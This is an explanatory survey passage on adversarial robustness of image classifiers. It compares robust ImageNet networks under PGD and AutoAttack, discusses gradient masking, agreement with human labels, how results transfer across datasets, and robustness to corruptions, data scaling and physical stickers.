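Robust accuracy on the full task has improved considerably. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), the best networks scored about 47% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and their clean accuracy was roughly 10 points below that of ordinary networks. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four networks that they describe as state of the art. All four had trained on three-step PGD at 4/255. Their accuracies on one sample of 1,000 images were:

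| Network | Weights | Clean | Under 100-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The best ImageNet results at 4/255 are slightly above 60%, though the sample is too small to be sure which of the top two is better. These results are not directly comparable with the 73.7% record on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10 has 10 classes rather than 1,000 and its record was measured with twice the perturbation budget per pixel.

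The table does not show which change helped most, because the two best networks are much larger than the others. ResNet-101 was also trained on a shorter schedule than the other three, which trained for 300 epochs with stronger data augmentation.

The benefit of pretraining is similarly hard to isolate. Starting from a network that already classifies ordinary images shortens adversarial training, which took only 40 epochs in the Imagenette experiments. But pretraining on web images does not replace adversarial training with labels. The CLIP encoder fine-tuned with LORE, without labels, reached only 17.8% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. Measuring the benefit would require training the same network from random and from pretrained weights, with the same total computation.

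PGD scores can be misleading on ImageNet too. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, the large XCiT-L12 network, trained with a single-step attack, beat the smaller XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD, 52.2% to 51.5%, but scored only 43.8% under AutoAttack. Retraining it with a two-step attack raised its AutoAttack score to 47.6%, above the smaller network's. The single-step training had apparently caused partial gradient masking.

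Some published comparisons of clean accuracy are also biased toward robust networks. Bunzel reports that one robust ImageNet network has a clean accuracy 0.4 points higher than an ordinary network of the same architecture. But many of Bunzel's accuracies for ordinary networks come from an older training recipe, so the difference is probably due to better training in general rather than adversarial training.

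A network can have high robust accuracy on ImageNet without categorizing images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with images designed so that two robust networks would classify them differently. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, for pictures that one network confidently labelled, for example, "lion" and the other "golden retriever". The search used only the networks' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it. They made 1,008 such images from eight classes, and each of 60 people chose between the two labels for 168 images.

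One person's choice matched the majority of the others about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which Reznik and colleagues describe as about chance. The average over the four networks has to be about 50%, because for every image exactly one of the two networks agrees with the person's choice. The results therefore show only that no network was clearly closer to people than the others.

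In their second, more informative comparison, they tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images still came from a search for pictures on which robust networks disagree, so the 14-point gap probably overstates the disagreement on ordinary photographs.

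### Rankings on other datasets

Multi-step adversarial training makes classifiers substantially more robust on all four datasets, and the most robust networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are large.

Small differences between methods are less likely to hold from one dataset to another. MART tied with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but beat it on Tiny-ImageNet. In the Random Self-Ensemble experiments, the second-best method on CIFAR-10 did worse than no defence on STL-10. The networks also differed between datasets in these comparisons, so the images may not be the only cause.

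Ding and colleagues kept the training method the same and changed the images. They compared the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST with a version that shows only the outlines as black-and-white edges:

| Images | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

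The edge pictures are harder for an ordinary classifier because much of the information is gone, but robust accuracy on them is 21 points higher. A dataset that is harder to classify can therefore be easier to classify robustly, and adding one to a paper may test robustness no better than MNIST does.

The benefit of extra data also depends on the dataset. In the same study, robust accuracy on versions of MNIST stopped improving at about 27,000 training images, while on versions of CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full training set. A method that mainly reduces overfitting could therefore appear to help on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST. A short comparison on medical scans or satellite photographs is better evidence of how a method will perform on those images than a two-point lead on CIFAR-10.

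### From pixel budgets to other changes

Most image changes that a deployed classifier encounters are not bound by a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes ImageNet-C, a standard test with 75 versions of the images, corrupted by noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion. Nobody optimizes these corruptions against a particular network, but they can change pixels by far more than 4/255.

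A training method that defends better against PGD attacks can be less effective against image corruptions such as blur and snow. On CIFAR-10, PGD training was a much stronger defence against PGD than Adversarial Noise Propagation, but it hardly reduced the errors caused by corruptions, while Adversarial Noise Propagation cut them by about a quarter.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image networks on six kinds of change without a pixel budget, including corruptions, artistic renderings and semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the change causes a network to get wrong. Across the networks, the average rate fell with the number of training images x:

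success rate ≈ 55.5 − 3.16 × log₁₀(x), in percent.

The formula gives a rate of about 36% for 1.2 million training images and 23% for 22 billion. A tenfold increase in network size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points, about the same as for that 18,000-fold increase in data. The two effects overlap because the larger networks also tended to have more training data. The most robust network, DINOv2-G, had an average rate of 10.3%. It was trained on a carefully selected set of images about 155 times smaller than the sets used for some networks that were nearly as robust.

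These results suggest that size and well-chosen data help against natural changes. They provide little evidence of robustness to an attacker who uses gradients, because every network was tested on the same changes, whereas PGD adapts each change to the network it attacks.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested whether training on one kind of change protects against related ones. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for three epochs, with geometric patterns overlaid on half of the training images, then tested them on new patterns. The protection carried over to new shapes but not to new colours, so the networks had apparently learned to ignore the colours they trained on rather than overlaid patterns in general. Six volunteers who labelled 25 patterned images at each of four opacity levels averaged over 93% accuracy at every level.

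This limits how well adversarial training protects against unforeseen attacks. It works against the changes in its threat model and some similar ones, but which changes count as similar depends on features the trainer may not have considered. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier work in which shifts of hue and saturation cut CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy to below 10%, though the objects stayed easy to recognize. Such a shift can change every pixel by far more than 8/255.

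Gupta and Passerone report that printed patches and stickers are among the most common ways to attack vision systems in the physical world. A sticker covers only a small part of the scene, but it can turn a black pixel white, a change about 64 times as large as 4/255. Blur, angle and lighting also vary between photographs. Robust accuracy at 4/255 therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy against stickers. A classifier that may encounter them needs to be tested on photographs of real stickers, taken at the distances and in the lighting expected in use.
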